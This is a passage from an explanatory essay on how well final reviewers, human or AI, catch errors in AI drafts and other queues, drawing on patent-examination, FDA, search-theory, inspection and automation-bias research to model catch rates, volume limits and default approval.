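| GS-13 | 12.0 | 27.5 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| GS-13, can sign some decisions alone | 11.0 | 25.3 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
| GS-14 | 10.2 | 23.4 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

The overall approval rate was 68%, so a rise of 10 to 19 points is large. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that if every examiner had as many hours per application as a GS-7 examiner, the patent office would issue about 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year.

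An examiner's approval rate jumps at a promotion and eventually drifts down while the examiner stays at that grade. After nine years at GS-14, it is more than five percentage points lower than when the examiner reached that grade. This timing makes it unlikely that examiners simply become more lenient with age and experience. They seem to get better at finding grounds for refusal until the next promotion takes away some of the time they need to do it.

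The loss of scrutiny was uneven, and rejections for obviousness declined most clearly. Their share of all rejections fell by five points between GS-7 and GS-14, while the other kinds levelled out. Rejections for obviousness take longer than those for lack of novelty, which need only one earlier document that covers the whole invention. To reject a patent as obvious, an examiner usually has to find several documents that together cover the invention and argue that an ordinary specialist would have combined them. Examiners also contributed a smaller share of the earlier documents cited in the patents they granted, which suggests that they were searching less.

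Under time pressure, the examiners kept doing the checks that needed little searching and cut back on the one that required piecing together several outside sources. This may be the paper's most useful result for people reviewing AI outputs, because catching an invented quotation or a misleading summary often requires that second kind of check.

The extra approvals might not have been mistakes, since junior examiners might have been refusing good inventions. Frakes and Wasserman tested this with about 172,000 American patents whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices use similar standards and spend more on each application. Patents granted by GS-14 examiners were seven percentage points less likely to have been approved in both places than patents granted by GS-7 examiners.

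The seven-point gap is an average over all of a senior examiner's patents, most of which would have been approved anyway. If about a quarter of them are extra approvals, and the rest are as good as before, the extra ones must be nearly 30 points less likely to succeed abroad. This calculation is rough and foreign offices are an imperfect standard, but it suggests that the extra approvals were much weaker than the usual ones. Some of them were probably fine.

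The main weakness is that promotion changes hours but also, at the top two steps, lets examiners sign decisions without a superior's review. They might approve more because nobody checks their work. Frakes and Wasserman reply that the rise begins several promotions earlier, and that examiners who were merely slacking would have no special reason to cut obviousness rejections. They concede that supervisors may informally relax their review before the rules allow it.

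### Approving after a repair

A more direct challenge comes from *Empirical Essays in Innovation Economics* (2019), much of which Wilson-deGrazia wrote while employed at the patent office. In the chapter on examiners, Wilson-deGrazia and two co-authors argue that experienced examiners have learned to fix applications before ruling on them. The examiner tells the applicant what is wrong and they agree on new wording, and the application then passes at the first official decision. The office calls this an examiner's amendment.

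Such repairs can be substantial even when they look small. In one patent application, the parties changed "which may include" to "selected from", among other edits. The change made an optional ingredient compulsory, so the patent covered much less.

After accounting for these amendments, Wilson-deGrazia and co-authors find that approvals at the first decision no longer rise with experience. They rise with seniority only at GS-14, and by less than earlier research indicated. Approvals with an amendment also narrowed the claims about as much as approvals that followed one formal rejection, and they cut the remaining wait by more than half. In the chapter, the researchers say that calls for more examination time therefore lack empirical support, and they warn that extra hours might discourage a useful shortcut. deGrazia, Pairolero and Teodorescu (2021) later published a journal article on the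 subject, *Examination incentives, learning, and patent office outcomes*.

The point about repairs is a good one, but it doesn't overturn the main finding. Wilson-deGrazia's chapter explains approvals at the first decision, while Frakes and Wasserman counted whether an application was ever approved. An amendment that replaces a rejection and later correction makes the approval come sooner, but it doesn't add to the total number of approvals unless the applicant would otherwise have given up.

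The amendments weaken the evidence on rejections more, because when an examiner settles an obviousness problem by telephone, no rejection appears in the file. The decline in those rejections may therefore partly reflect quicker repairs. Repairs less clearly explain the weaker results in Europe and Japan. The chapter reports that examination quality differs between GS-14 examiners and their juniors.

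Matcham's *Using Economic Models to Evaluate the Efficacy of U.S. Patent Examination* is more positive about the office as a whole. Its model implies that screening works relatively well, largely because examiners are well motivated, and that limiting negotiations could improve the results. A shortage of time could still be harmful, because conscientious people can do a decent job overall yet miss more when they have half as long.

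An AI approval queue also needs to show whether the reviewer is doing less or repairing more. If a journalist corrects a wrong name in a draft and then approves it, the system may log an ordinary approval. A rising approval rate could then mean either, and someone would have to compare the drafts with the released versions to find out which.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The patent results concern the time a reviewer has for each item, while research on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, concerns what happens as a fixed date approaches. Since a 1992 law, drug companies have paid fees towards the cost of review, and the agency has worked to deadlines. The deadlines became six months for priority drugs and, from 1997, ten months for most others.

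Daniel Carpenter of Harvard and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before a deadline had a 14% chance of later leaving the market or receiving a "black box" warning, a severe warning printed on the label. The chance for other drugs was 3%. The FDA said it couldn't replicate the numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*.

KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks* describes the correction Carpenter then published. He admitted leaving out four or five black box warnings but said the FDA's records had "missed a whole bunch" too. The new figures were 15% for 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% for 226 others.

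The ratio had fallen from nearly five to three, and it rested on few cases. Fifteen per cent of 88 is about 13 drugs, and 5% of 226 is about 11. If four of those 13 turned out to be errors, the rate near the deadline would drop to about 10%. That margin is uncomfortably small, because the two sides were disputing whether each had overlooked several warnings.

In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) studied the question again over a longer period and with more measures of harm, including safety alerts. They found that decisions clustered just before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems afterwards. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees led them to suspect that the problem lay in the last stage of review, when the agency settles what the label will say and how to manage the risks. If so,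 reviewers may have studied the drug itself for months and then rushed the instructions for using it safely.

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed this in *Time Enough for Safety*. They said the data contained clear errors and the analysis left out obvious confounding factors, other things that could produce the same pattern. After cleaning the data and including those factors, they found the link neither robust nor statistically significant. Clark Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had also written the agency's reply to the 2008 study. As in the patent dispute, a critic worked for the agency being criticized, so he had a stake in the answer and probably knew its records better than an outsider would.

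Drug approvals almost certainly did pile up near the deadline. Douglas Throckmorton, an official at the FDA's drug centre, said that the vast majority of new drugs were approved at or just before it. Carpenter's corrected figures show only 88 of 314 (28%), so the two men were presumably defining "just before" differently.

It is much less certain whether the deadline made those approvals worse. Approval dates are not random, and reviewers may take the full ten months on a drug because a side effect worries them. Such a drug would be more likely both to gain approval near the deadline and to need a warning later, even if the deadline did no harm. Carpenter and colleagues compared drugs with similar recorded characteristics, but this method, called matching, can't account for doubts that nobody wrote down. However, a result that is not statistically significant is weak evidence of safety when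 serious problems are this rare. The patent study is better evidence on whether time pressure changes approvals.

The drug research still helps explain why a reviewer might give way. A missed deadline is easy to see and the punishment comes quickly, whereas the harm from a poor decision is uncertain and may take years to appear, if it ever does. An agency that cares about both speed and accuracy will therefore feel more pressure over speed. Carpenter and colleagues also allow that the deadlines could be worthwhile overall if patients benefit enough from getting drugs sooner.

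Not every time limit has this effect. They give the example of a dean who forbids professors to spend more than 30 minutes grading a paper. If the professors were already taking 15 minutes, the rule changes little or nothing, but if they were taking an hour, the students may get worse feedback. Before setting a target for a news desk or an AI approval queue, a manager could apply the same test by timing how long reviewers take over an item when nobody is hurrying them, including the items that need a phone call or a second document.

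## Calculating what one reviewer adds

The time a reviewer takes when nobody is hurrying them is one of the numbers needed to estimate what that reviewer is worth. The baseline is the same pipeline without a reviewer, where everything that reaches the last step goes out. The reviewer's net contribution is the harm they prevent minus what the review costs:

net contribution = *N* × *p* × *d* × *L* − cost of false alarms − cost of delay − cost of labour

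*N* is the number of items that reach the reviewer, *p* is the error share (*e* in the earlier table) and *d* is the catch rate (*c* in that table). Their product is the number of errors the reviewer stops. *L* is the average loss from releasing one error, measured in money or in minutes of somebody's work, as long as the costs are in the same unit.

A reviewer can raise many false alarms for each error caught. In See's *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*, 82 inspectors examined parts used in nuclear weapons. They rejected 85% of the defective parts, but also 35% of the good ones. At those rates, a reviewer with 1,000 items, 2% of them bad, would stop 17 bad items and 343 good ones. That is about 20 false alarms per catch, so a released error would have to do about 20 times as much harm as a false alarm to justify the review, even before counting delay and wages.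 People who approve routine AI outputs are probably much less suspicious than weapons inspectors, but the same calculation applies.

Delay affects every item, including the good ones. *L* also needs care because some errors do more harm than others. If a reviewer catches the misspellings but misses the invented quotations, multiplying the number of catches by an average loss will overstate the benefit.

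### Time per item

The catch rate depends on how long the reviewer spends on each item. Search theorists and industrial-inspection researchers use the same curve for this:

*d* = *m* × [1 − exp(−*t*/*τ*)], with *t* = *T*/*N*

Here *T* is the reviewer's total time and *t* is the time per item. The ceiling *m* is the catch rate the reviewer would reach with unlimited time. The time constant *τ* (tau) is the number of seconds the reviewer must spend on an item to have a 63% chance of finding an error they are able to find, so a larger *τ* means a slower search. The function exp(*x*) is *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*.

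The curve goes back to B. O. Koopman's work for the US Navy in the 1940s. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) derives it for an aircraft that flies at random over a patch of sea and spots everything within a fixed distance. If the aircraft's path is divided into *n* short pieces that together sweep an area *C* times the size of the patch, each piece has a *C*/*n* chance of passing over the target. The chance that they all miss is (1 − *C*/*n*)^*n*, which approaches exp(−*C*) as the pieces get shorter. An aircraft that sweeps an area equal to the whole patch (*C* = 1) finds the target only 63% of the time, because its path crosses itself and leaves gaps. A perfectly orderly search with a perfect sensor would find it every time. For a reviewer, *t*/*τ* takes the place of *C*.

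In Koopman's basic formula, the probability of finding a target approaches 1 as search time increases, but people often fail to find real targets however long they search. *What probability distribution describes search?* (2019), a review of research on soldiers looking for targets, therefore multiplies the formula by a maximum below 1. In one experiment with 42 observers, the best observer's maximum was 36% or 76% above the average performer's, depending on image quality. The maximum for a single final reviewer may therefore depend heavily on who that reviewer is.

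Airport security provides a test closer to reviewing. In *Two-component model of security inspection*, Ghylin, Drury and Schwaninger fitted the curve to data from 416 screeners, who each judged 40 X-ray images of bags, half of which contained a bomb. The curve fitted well, with an average *r*² (the share of variation it accounts for) above 0.8. They interpret the rising part of the curve as a shortage of time and the flat part as a shortage of information. If the company is lying, a Reuters journalist who has only the press release is on the flat part, short of information, and another ten minutes with the release won't help.

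Checking text differs from reading X-ray images. A reviewer who has to phone a source learns nothing until the source answers, so their catch rate may stay at zero for several minutes and then jump. De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, noted that the exponential curve seemed fairly realistic for many military uses but had definite drawbacks elsewhere. The curve is good enough to show how volume matters, but not to predict how many errors a reviewer will miss on a given day.

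### The ceiling on catches

Putting *T*/*N* into the curve gives the total number of errors caught:

catches = *N* × *p* × *m* × [1 − exp(−*T*/(*N* × *τ*))]

When *N* is very large, *T*/(*N* × *τ*) is very small. For a small number *x*, 1 − exp(−*x*) is almost equal to *x*, so the bracket becomes *T*/(*N* × *τ*) and the two *N*s cancel. Total catches therefore approach

*p* × *m* × *T*/*τ*

and go no higher, however many items arrive. The share caught is that fixed number divided by a growing number of errors, so it falls towards zero.

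Suppose, using invented numbers, that the reviewer has six hours, *τ* is 60 seconds, *m* is 0.9 and 2% of items are bad. The ceiling is 0.02 × 0.9 × 21,600/60, or about 6.5 errors. The last column differs only in assuming that the reviewer needs ten seconds to open and read each item before the search begins.

| Items | Seconds per item | Errors arriving | Errors caught | Share caught | Errors released | Caught with a ten-second start |
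|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 216 | 2 | 1.75 | 88% | 0.25 | 1.74 |
| 360 | 60 | 7.2 | 4.1 | 57% | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | 21.6 | 20 | 5.4 | 27% | 14.6 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 2.2 | 200 | 6.4 | 3% | 193.6 | 0 |

The reviewer catches the most errors at 10,000 items, the highest of the four volumes, but nearly 194 errors a day still get through, compared with one every four days at the lowest volume.

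The ceiling on catches doesn't depend on the exact shape of the curve. Every reviewer has a maximum rate of catches per hour, so the most they can catch in six hours is six times that rate. An orderly reviewer, who never looks at the same thing twice, would reach 6.5 catches at 360 items and stay at 6.5 as the number of items grew.

The last column is probably more realistic, and its results are worse. Catches peak at about 3.8, when the reviewer checks roughly 500 items, and fall to zero at 2,160, when opening the items takes up the whole six hours. A reviewer facing 10,000 items would catch more by spending about 40 seconds on each of 500 items and releasing the rest unread than by glancing at them all.

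Time per item equals *T*/*N* only when the number of items limits how long the reviewer can spend on each. A Reuters alert has to go out within seconds even on a day with few alerts, so halving their number would hardly change the time available for checking.

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) makes the same point about volume as a condition on institutions: the number of items times the reviewer time each one needs must not exceed the reviewer time available. In the example above, a reviewer who spends three minutes on each item, for a catch rate of 86%, could review at most 120 items. Beyond that limit, some items go unreviewed or all of them get a less thorough review. The organisation mostly learns about the errors it catches, *N* × *p* × *d*, while the number it misses, *N* × *p* × (1 − *d*), keeps growing with volume.

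Naito also shows that if the workload grows by a constant percentage each year and reviewer time by a constant amount, the workload eventually exceeds reviewer time, however much spare time there was at the start. At 30% growth a year, doubling reviewer time once, with no further increases, delays this by only 2.6 years. The paper is theoretical, and Naito has not calibrated the condition against real institutions. It covers places open to any submitter, such as patent offices and academic journals, whereas a newspaper that generates its own AI drafts can generate fewer.

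### How long a check is worth

Some reviewers can choose how long to spend on each item. *The optimum speed of visual inspection using a random search strategy* (1992) used the random-search curve to balance the cost of an inspector's time against the cost of errors. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, applies similar reasoning to people checking AI drafts.

Lijo's reviewer should keep checking until another minute is likely to prevent less than a minute's worth of harm. With no ceiling on detection (*m* = 1), the best checking time is *τ* × ln(*p*/*p*†), where ln is the natural logarithm and *p*† is the error share below which checking isn't worthwhile. This threshold equals *τ*/(*L* − *R*), where *R* is the time needed to repair an error found before release. If *τ* is 5 minutes, a released error does 600 minutes' worth of harm and a repair takes 10 minutes, the threshold is about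 0.85%. The reviewer should then spend about 12 minutes on a draft from a tool that is wrong 10% of the time, and about 4 minutes if the tool is wrong 2% of the time.

In both cases, 0.85% of the released drafts are still wrong. A sensible reviewer uses a better tool to save time, so this share doesn't fall until the tool is good enough to go unchecked. By Lijo's calculation, someone would have to check 352 drafts in a row and find no errors to show with 95% confidence that the tool's error rate is below the threshold for skipping review.

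Overestimating the tool's reliability wastes more time than underestimating it. A reviewer who thinks the tool is ten times as reliable as it is can save about 12 minutes of working time per draft but lose 33.5 minutes overall once the extra errors come back. A reviewer who thinks it is ten times less reliable than it is wastes only about 7 minutes.

Lijo tested parts of this with an AI model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, as the reviewer, so the results aren't evidence about people. The model checked one-page briefs on three companies' results against their official filings, looking up one line at a time. With 0, 1, 3 and 9 lookups, it caught 0%, 32%, 48% and 100% of the planted errors. An exponential fitted these results slightly better than a straight line, but with only 25 flawed drafts at each level, the difference is weak evidence for the exponential.

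In another test, 30% of the drafts contained an error. When Lijo told the reviewing model the true error rate, no errors got through. When the prompt gave the rate as 3%, the model looked nothing up for 29 of 40 drafts, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. Every missed error was on a line the model had not looked up. Adding an instruction to treat the drafter's track record as unverified made little difference.

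The AI drafter, a smaller Claude model, made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. On 20 of them, Lijo compared drafting plus full review with having Sonnet write the brief alone. The reviewed version cost 2.2 times as much, took 3.2 times as long and was no more accurate. This may be the result most relevant to net contribution, because even a perfect catch rate prevents few errors when *p* is close to zero.

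### Two reviewers with the same approval rate

Suppose 1,000 items contain ten bad ones, and two reviewers each approve 97% of the items and reject the other 30. The first reviewer stops nine of the ten bad items and 21 good ones. The second rejects 30 at random and stops 0.3 bad items on average.

Suppose each released error wastes 600 minutes, each false alarm wastes 5, and each reviewer spends six hours. Ignoring delay, the first reviewer saves 5,400 minutes and uses 465, for a net contribution of 4,935. The second saves 180 and uses about 509, so the organisation would be better off without that reviewer.

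Someone could quickly tell the two reviewers apart by reading what they rejected. Nearly a third of the first reviewer's rejections are real errors, compared with about one in a hundred of the second's. Sampling approved items is much slower, since 100 of them would contain an average of about one error if the second reviewer approved them and 0.1 if the first did. But reading the rejections can't show how many errors a reviewer missed. A reviewer who caught nine errors out of 100 could have the same rejections as one who caught nine out of ten.

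### Errors that everyone misses

Most reviewers come after another check, and the two may miss the same errors. Suppose there are 100 errors, half easy to spot and half hard. An upstream filter catches 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, which is 50% overall. The reviewer, tested separately on the same mix, does equally well.

The filter misses 50 errors, of which 5 are easy and 45 are hard. The reviewer catches 4.5 of each kind, or 9 in total, which is 18% of the errors that reach them. Applying the reviewer's 50% test score to all 50 errors would give 25, which is far too high. A reviewer who was instead good at the hard errors and poor at the easy ones would catch about 41. The choice of a final reviewer should therefore depend on which errors get past the filter, and any test of the reviewer should use errors of that kind.

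People and AI systems share more blind spots on some tasks than on others. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) compared people and four AI models at detecting AI-generated images presented as legal evidence. Across 999 images, the correlation in which images they got right was .66 to .84 between any two models, but only .26 to .34 between people and any single model. On this evidence, a person is a more useful second check than another model, though their errors still overlap somewhat with the model's. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites mammography, where lesions that are difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI.

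A reviewer who checks only the cases an AI flags will miss the errors in every case it fails to flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on an American food-assistance programme, compared human review of AI-flagged cases alone with a combination of flags and ordinary review. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions met the target with flags alone and 25 with the combination. When it flagged 100% of them, the numbers rose to only 21 and 27. The AI could not detect some kinds of error at any setting, so only people reviewing unflagged cases could find them.

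### What happens upstream

Counting catches assumes that the error share would be the same without the reviewer. But people upstream may take more care because somebody will look at their work, or less care because somebody else will catch the mistakes. If the error share is *p*₀ without a reviewer and *p*₁ with one, the number of released errors that the reviewer prevents is

*N* × [*p*₀ − *p*₁ × (1 − *d*)]

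In the earlier example, the reviewer screens 1,000 items and catches 27% of the errors. Without a reviewer, 20 errors go out. If having one makes the people upstream a little careless, and the error share rises from 2% to 2.5%, the reviewer catches 6.8 errors instead of 5.4, but 18.2 still go out. Adding the reviewer therefore reduces the errors that go out by fewer than two. The reduction disappears if the error share reaches about 2.75%.

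At 10,000 items, where the catch rate is 3%, a rise in the error rate before review from 2% to 2.07% would cancel everything the reviewer catches. If other people took more care and the error rate fell by the same amount, the reviewer's value would double. At high volume, the reviewer's effect on other people's behaviour can easily matter more than the catches, and that effect may be good or bad.

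There is some evidence for the pessimistic version. Drury and colleagues report in *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* that engineers who design products often also write the inspection procedures, falsely assuming that inspectors will catch everything. Error rates in most inspection tasks are 20% to 30%. Some of Gieber's Wisconsin editors similarly left agency mistakes to proofreaders who were mainly comparing type with copy. A rewrite editor in Cleveland who knows that the reporter will read the draft again could easily do the same.

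Producers may also be careful only about what the reviewer checks or charges for. Naito cites the European Patent Office, which introduced new fees for excess claims in 2008. Applicants then filed fewer claims but kept the breadth of their protection. Someone whose drafts are repeatedly returned for missing sources might likewise learn to add sources without checking that they support the text.

Rejections can also improve the upstream system, and even a badly overloaded reviewer may be useful for this. Suppose a quarter of the errors come from one fault, such as an AI tool misreading a particular field. At 1,000 items a day, the fault causes five errors, and the reviewer has about an 80% chance of catching at least one. At 10,000 items, it causes 50, and the chance of catching at least one is still about 80%, even though the reviewer now catches only 3% of them. This assumes the version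 of the example with no ten-second start. Somebody also has to trace the rejected item back to its cause. If they do, a single catch could prevent thousands of errors over the following months. If the reviewer just fixes the item and approves it, the same fault will produce another 50 errors the next day.

None of these researchers measured how much a final reviewer changes how carefully people work upstream of an AI queue. To find out, an organisation would have to tell some teams handling low-risk items that nobody will check their work, then compare their error share with that of teams who expect a review. Secretly removing the reviewer from a random share of items would measure only the errors the reviewer catches, since everyone upstream would still expect a review.

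## Why reviewers come to approve by default

A reviewer with enough time and information to spot an error can still let it through. Often this happens through default approval, which means approving an item unless something about it prompts a closer look. Some reviewers adopt this as a policy, while others start doing it without deciding to. Experiments have found at least four processes that lead people to approve by default, and each can lower the share of errors they catch even when they have plenty of time.

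### Prompts that stop being read

People respond less and less to something that keeps repeating, an effect psychologists call habituation. Approval prompts are likely to cause it because they look the same every time and are usually harmless. Most of the relevant experiments use computer security warnings, which are much like the prompts that ask someone to approve a coding agent's next command.

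Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), scanned the brains of 15 people for half an hour a day on five consecutive days. Each day the participants saw 40 warnings four times each, mixed with ordinary software screenshots, while an eye tracker counted how often their gaze settled on each image. The average per warning fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Activity in the brain's visual-processing areas also fell as the warnings repeated. Attention partly recovered after a day's rest, but not enough to stop the decline.

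Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, found a sharp fall in visual processing at the second exposure. In *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) showed 22 people the same images six times and found that their brain response kept falling throughout. It fell at a broadly similar rate for warnings and neutral screenshots, so an alarming message did little to prevent habituation. Activity rose in brain regions associated with mind wandering, although that is only indirect evidence of what people were thinking about.

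Because a brain scan can't show whether people make worse decisions, Vance and colleagues also ran a field experiment. Each weekday for three weeks, 102 students used their own phones to download and rank three apps from a store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that requested one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card, and the students had passed a quiz on the list. Among students whose warnings always looked the same, the share of risky apps rejected fell from 87% to 55%, even though they saw only about five warnings a day.

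Students whose warnings kept changing in appearance still rejected 76% of risky apps at the end, 21 percentage points more than those whose warnings stayed the same. Both groups had seen nothing bad happen when they accepted, so the gap is good evidence of habituation rather than of students learning that accepting was harmless. The fall from 87% to 76% among students with changing warnings could have other causes, including boredom. The students also still cared about the risks, rating their concern about the forbidden permissions at 6 out of 7 on average in a survey afterwards.

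A habituated reviewer recognises the prompt instead of reading it. Vance and colleagues cite an online experiment by Bravo-Lillo and others, in which people saw the same dialog box many times in quick succession before its text changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. Prompts from other sources may add to the problem. *The Fog of Warnings* reports that habituation to harmless notifications carries over to security warnings, even if people can consciously tell the two apart.

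AI drafts vary more than warnings do, so a reviewer probably habituates to the approval screen sooner than to the text on it. Habituation to the screen still matters if the system uses it to flag a missing source or a low confidence score.

### When bad items are rare

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search for targets in images somewhat like the ones airport baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. This tendency to miss a larger fraction of targets when they are rare is called the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) lists later demonstrations with baggage scans, mammograms, skin lesions and driving hazards.

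One explanation comes from signal detection theory, which separates two parts of a reviewer's performance. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can tell bad items from good ones. The threshold, or criterion, is how suspicious an item must look before the reviewer stops it.

Suppose each item has a score for how suspicious it looks to the reviewer. Scores average 0 for good items and 2.5 for bad ones. Both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so some good items look worse than some bad ones. The reviewer stops every item that scores above a set threshold. This table shows the expected results for 10,000 items, of which 100 are bad.

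| Threshold | Bad items missed | Good items stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 11 | 1,046 |
| 2.0 | 31 | 225 |
| 3.1 | 73 | 10 |
| Approve everything | 100 | 0 |

The threshold of 1.25 would produce the fewest mistakes if half the items were bad. With only 1% bad, it produces more than 1,000 mistakes, nearly all of them false alarms. A reviewer who gets tired of stopping good items and raises the threshold to 2.0 makes far fewer mistakes but misses almost three times as many bad items, even though their sensitivity hasn't changed. A reviewer who only wanted to make the fewest mistakes would raise it to about 3.1 and miss 73% of the bad items.

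Whether the shift is a mistake depends on how much harm a missed bad item does compared with a wrongly stopped good one. Moving the threshold back from 2.0 to 1.25 catches about 20 more bad items and stops about 820 more good ones, which is about 40 false alarms per extra catch. This would be worthwhile when screening luggage for bombs but not when checking internal memos for typing errors.

Experiments mostly support the idea that the threshold moves. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People set a much higher threshold when targets were rare, by about 1.8 standard deviations, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices. The true shift is probably smaller than 1.8, because small studies tended to report the largest effects, a common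 sign that weaker results went unpublished.

The shift was also larger when people learned after every item whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Few people who approve AI outputs immediately learn whether each decision was right, so laboratory results may overstate the shift among them.

Rarity can also make people stricter. Caruso and colleagues describe sorting tasks without feedback in which people broadened their idea of the target as it became rarer. By the same process, a reviewer who rarely sees a seriously misleading draft might begin to reject mildly misleading ones. In *Hip fracture or not?*, experts were more willing to diagnose a fracture when fractures were common, while novices were more willing when they were rare. For text, where "misleading" has no sharp boundary, it would be unwise to assume that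 rarity always makes a reviewer more lenient.

### Slips, wandering minds and rare kinds of error

Researchers still disagree about how much of the low-prevalence effect comes from the threshold. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), suspected that people often saw the target but had already pressed the wrong key. They asked 20 people to look for tools among other objects, and let half of them reverse their previous answer. The people who couldn't reverse an answer missed 10% of the tools when 50% of the images contained one, 19% when 10% did and 31% when 2% did. Those who could missed 4%, 10% and 10%.

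Some misses were evidently slips that people noticed a moment too late. The remaining rise from 4% to 10% was not statistically significant, but ten people are too few to rule out a real increase. Fleck and Mitroff's participants averaged less than three seconds per image. A reviewer quickly checking short alerts might make the same kind of slip, but someone spending several minutes on a medical letter probably wouldn't.

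Other experiments suggest that hasty key presses aren't the whole explanation. *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (Schneier, 2010) reproduces the abstract of a study in which Wolfe and Michael Van Wert put a target in 98% of simulated bags. False alarms rose, as expected if people lowered their threshold for answering "yes", but people did not speed up these very frequent answers.

Radiologists also miss a larger share of cancers when cancers are rare, although they work much more slowly. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe compared how radiologists read the same cases in ordinary clinical work and in one sitting of 100 cases, half with cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the single sitting. Wolfe cautioned that 30% was not their normal miss rate, because the set included many difficult cases, and that the misses were not misbehaviour (WBUR, 2011).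 A test session differs from a day in the clinic in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

The newest explanation is inattention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of images and attributed most misses of rare targets to drifting attention. Both this and the threshold account may be true, since the same person may see one doubtful item and pass it, then fail to take in the next. Telling reviewers to be more suspicious won't help with items they didn't take in.

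The rarity of each kind of error may matter as well as the overall error share. Mitroff and Adam Biggs analysed a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted 27% of these very rare items, compared with 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. An AI queue with an error share of 2% could contain 20 kinds of error at 0.1% each. Its reviewer might catch most wrong dates but miss an invented court case that appears only once a year.

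### Following the machine's answer

Automation bias means following a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. It starts with a ready-made answer, which for a final reviewer is the AI draft. The reviewer relies on that answer instead of weighing the evidence independently, especially when the system has usually been right.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested this with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual sources. The researchers randomly assigned 22 to receive the advice unaltered and 22 to receive it with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

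Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages include the three cases with no planted errors. If both groups did equally well on those, the adjusted gap on the other three was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was presumably larger.

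However, not all of that gap is automation bias. In the three altered cases, one group received bad advice and the other received good advice, so the gap also includes the benefit of the good advice. A third group working without ChatGPT would have shown how much harm the bad advice did by itself. Everyone in the trial was trained, so it can't show whether the training helped, only that 20 hours of it was not enough to prevent the problem.

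An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues is stronger evidence that bad advice misleads people. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reports that 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Even inexperienced radiologists would probably get more than one in five right unaided, so the wrong suggestions almost certainly caused some of their errors.

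Experience helped, but not enough. Knowing the subject lets reviewers form their own view to weigh against the machine's, but it doesn't ensure that they do. A journalist who reads a suggested alert before the press release may end up searching the release for the sentence that supports the alert.

### Behind an earlier check

A reviewer may also look less carefully because a person or machine has already checked the same work. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to find defects in 320 images of circuit boards. Some worked alone. Others received boards that a robot appeared to have already marked for defects, and were told to correct any mistakes it had made. The robot was a real industrial arm, but its inspections were staged and the researchers had prepared the marks.

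The robot marked the first 240 images perfectly but missed five of the 24 defects in the last 80. Students working alone found an average of 4.23 of those five (about 85%), while students working after the robot found 3.30 (66%).

The images were blurred except for a small square that the students moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record where they looked and for how long. Both groups uncovered about 90% of each board and spent about the same time on it. That time fell from 19 seconds per image at the start to 11 by the end. Both groups said they had worked hard and felt responsible for the result. Cymek and colleagues suggest that students working after the robot kept searching the boards but took in less of what they saw. An organisation that logged only time spent and pages opened would have seen no difference between the groups.

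The evidence for this is fairly thin. The comparison rests on five defects, and the reported significance level of .029 seems to come from a one-tailed test; a two-tailed test would give roughly .07. The experiment also can't fully separate reduced effort from the low-prevalence effect, because the students who worked second, after the robot, had gone through 240 images without a single unmarked defect. Many real reviewers are in the same position, because a good filter makes the remaining errors rare and also gives the reviewer a reason to relax.

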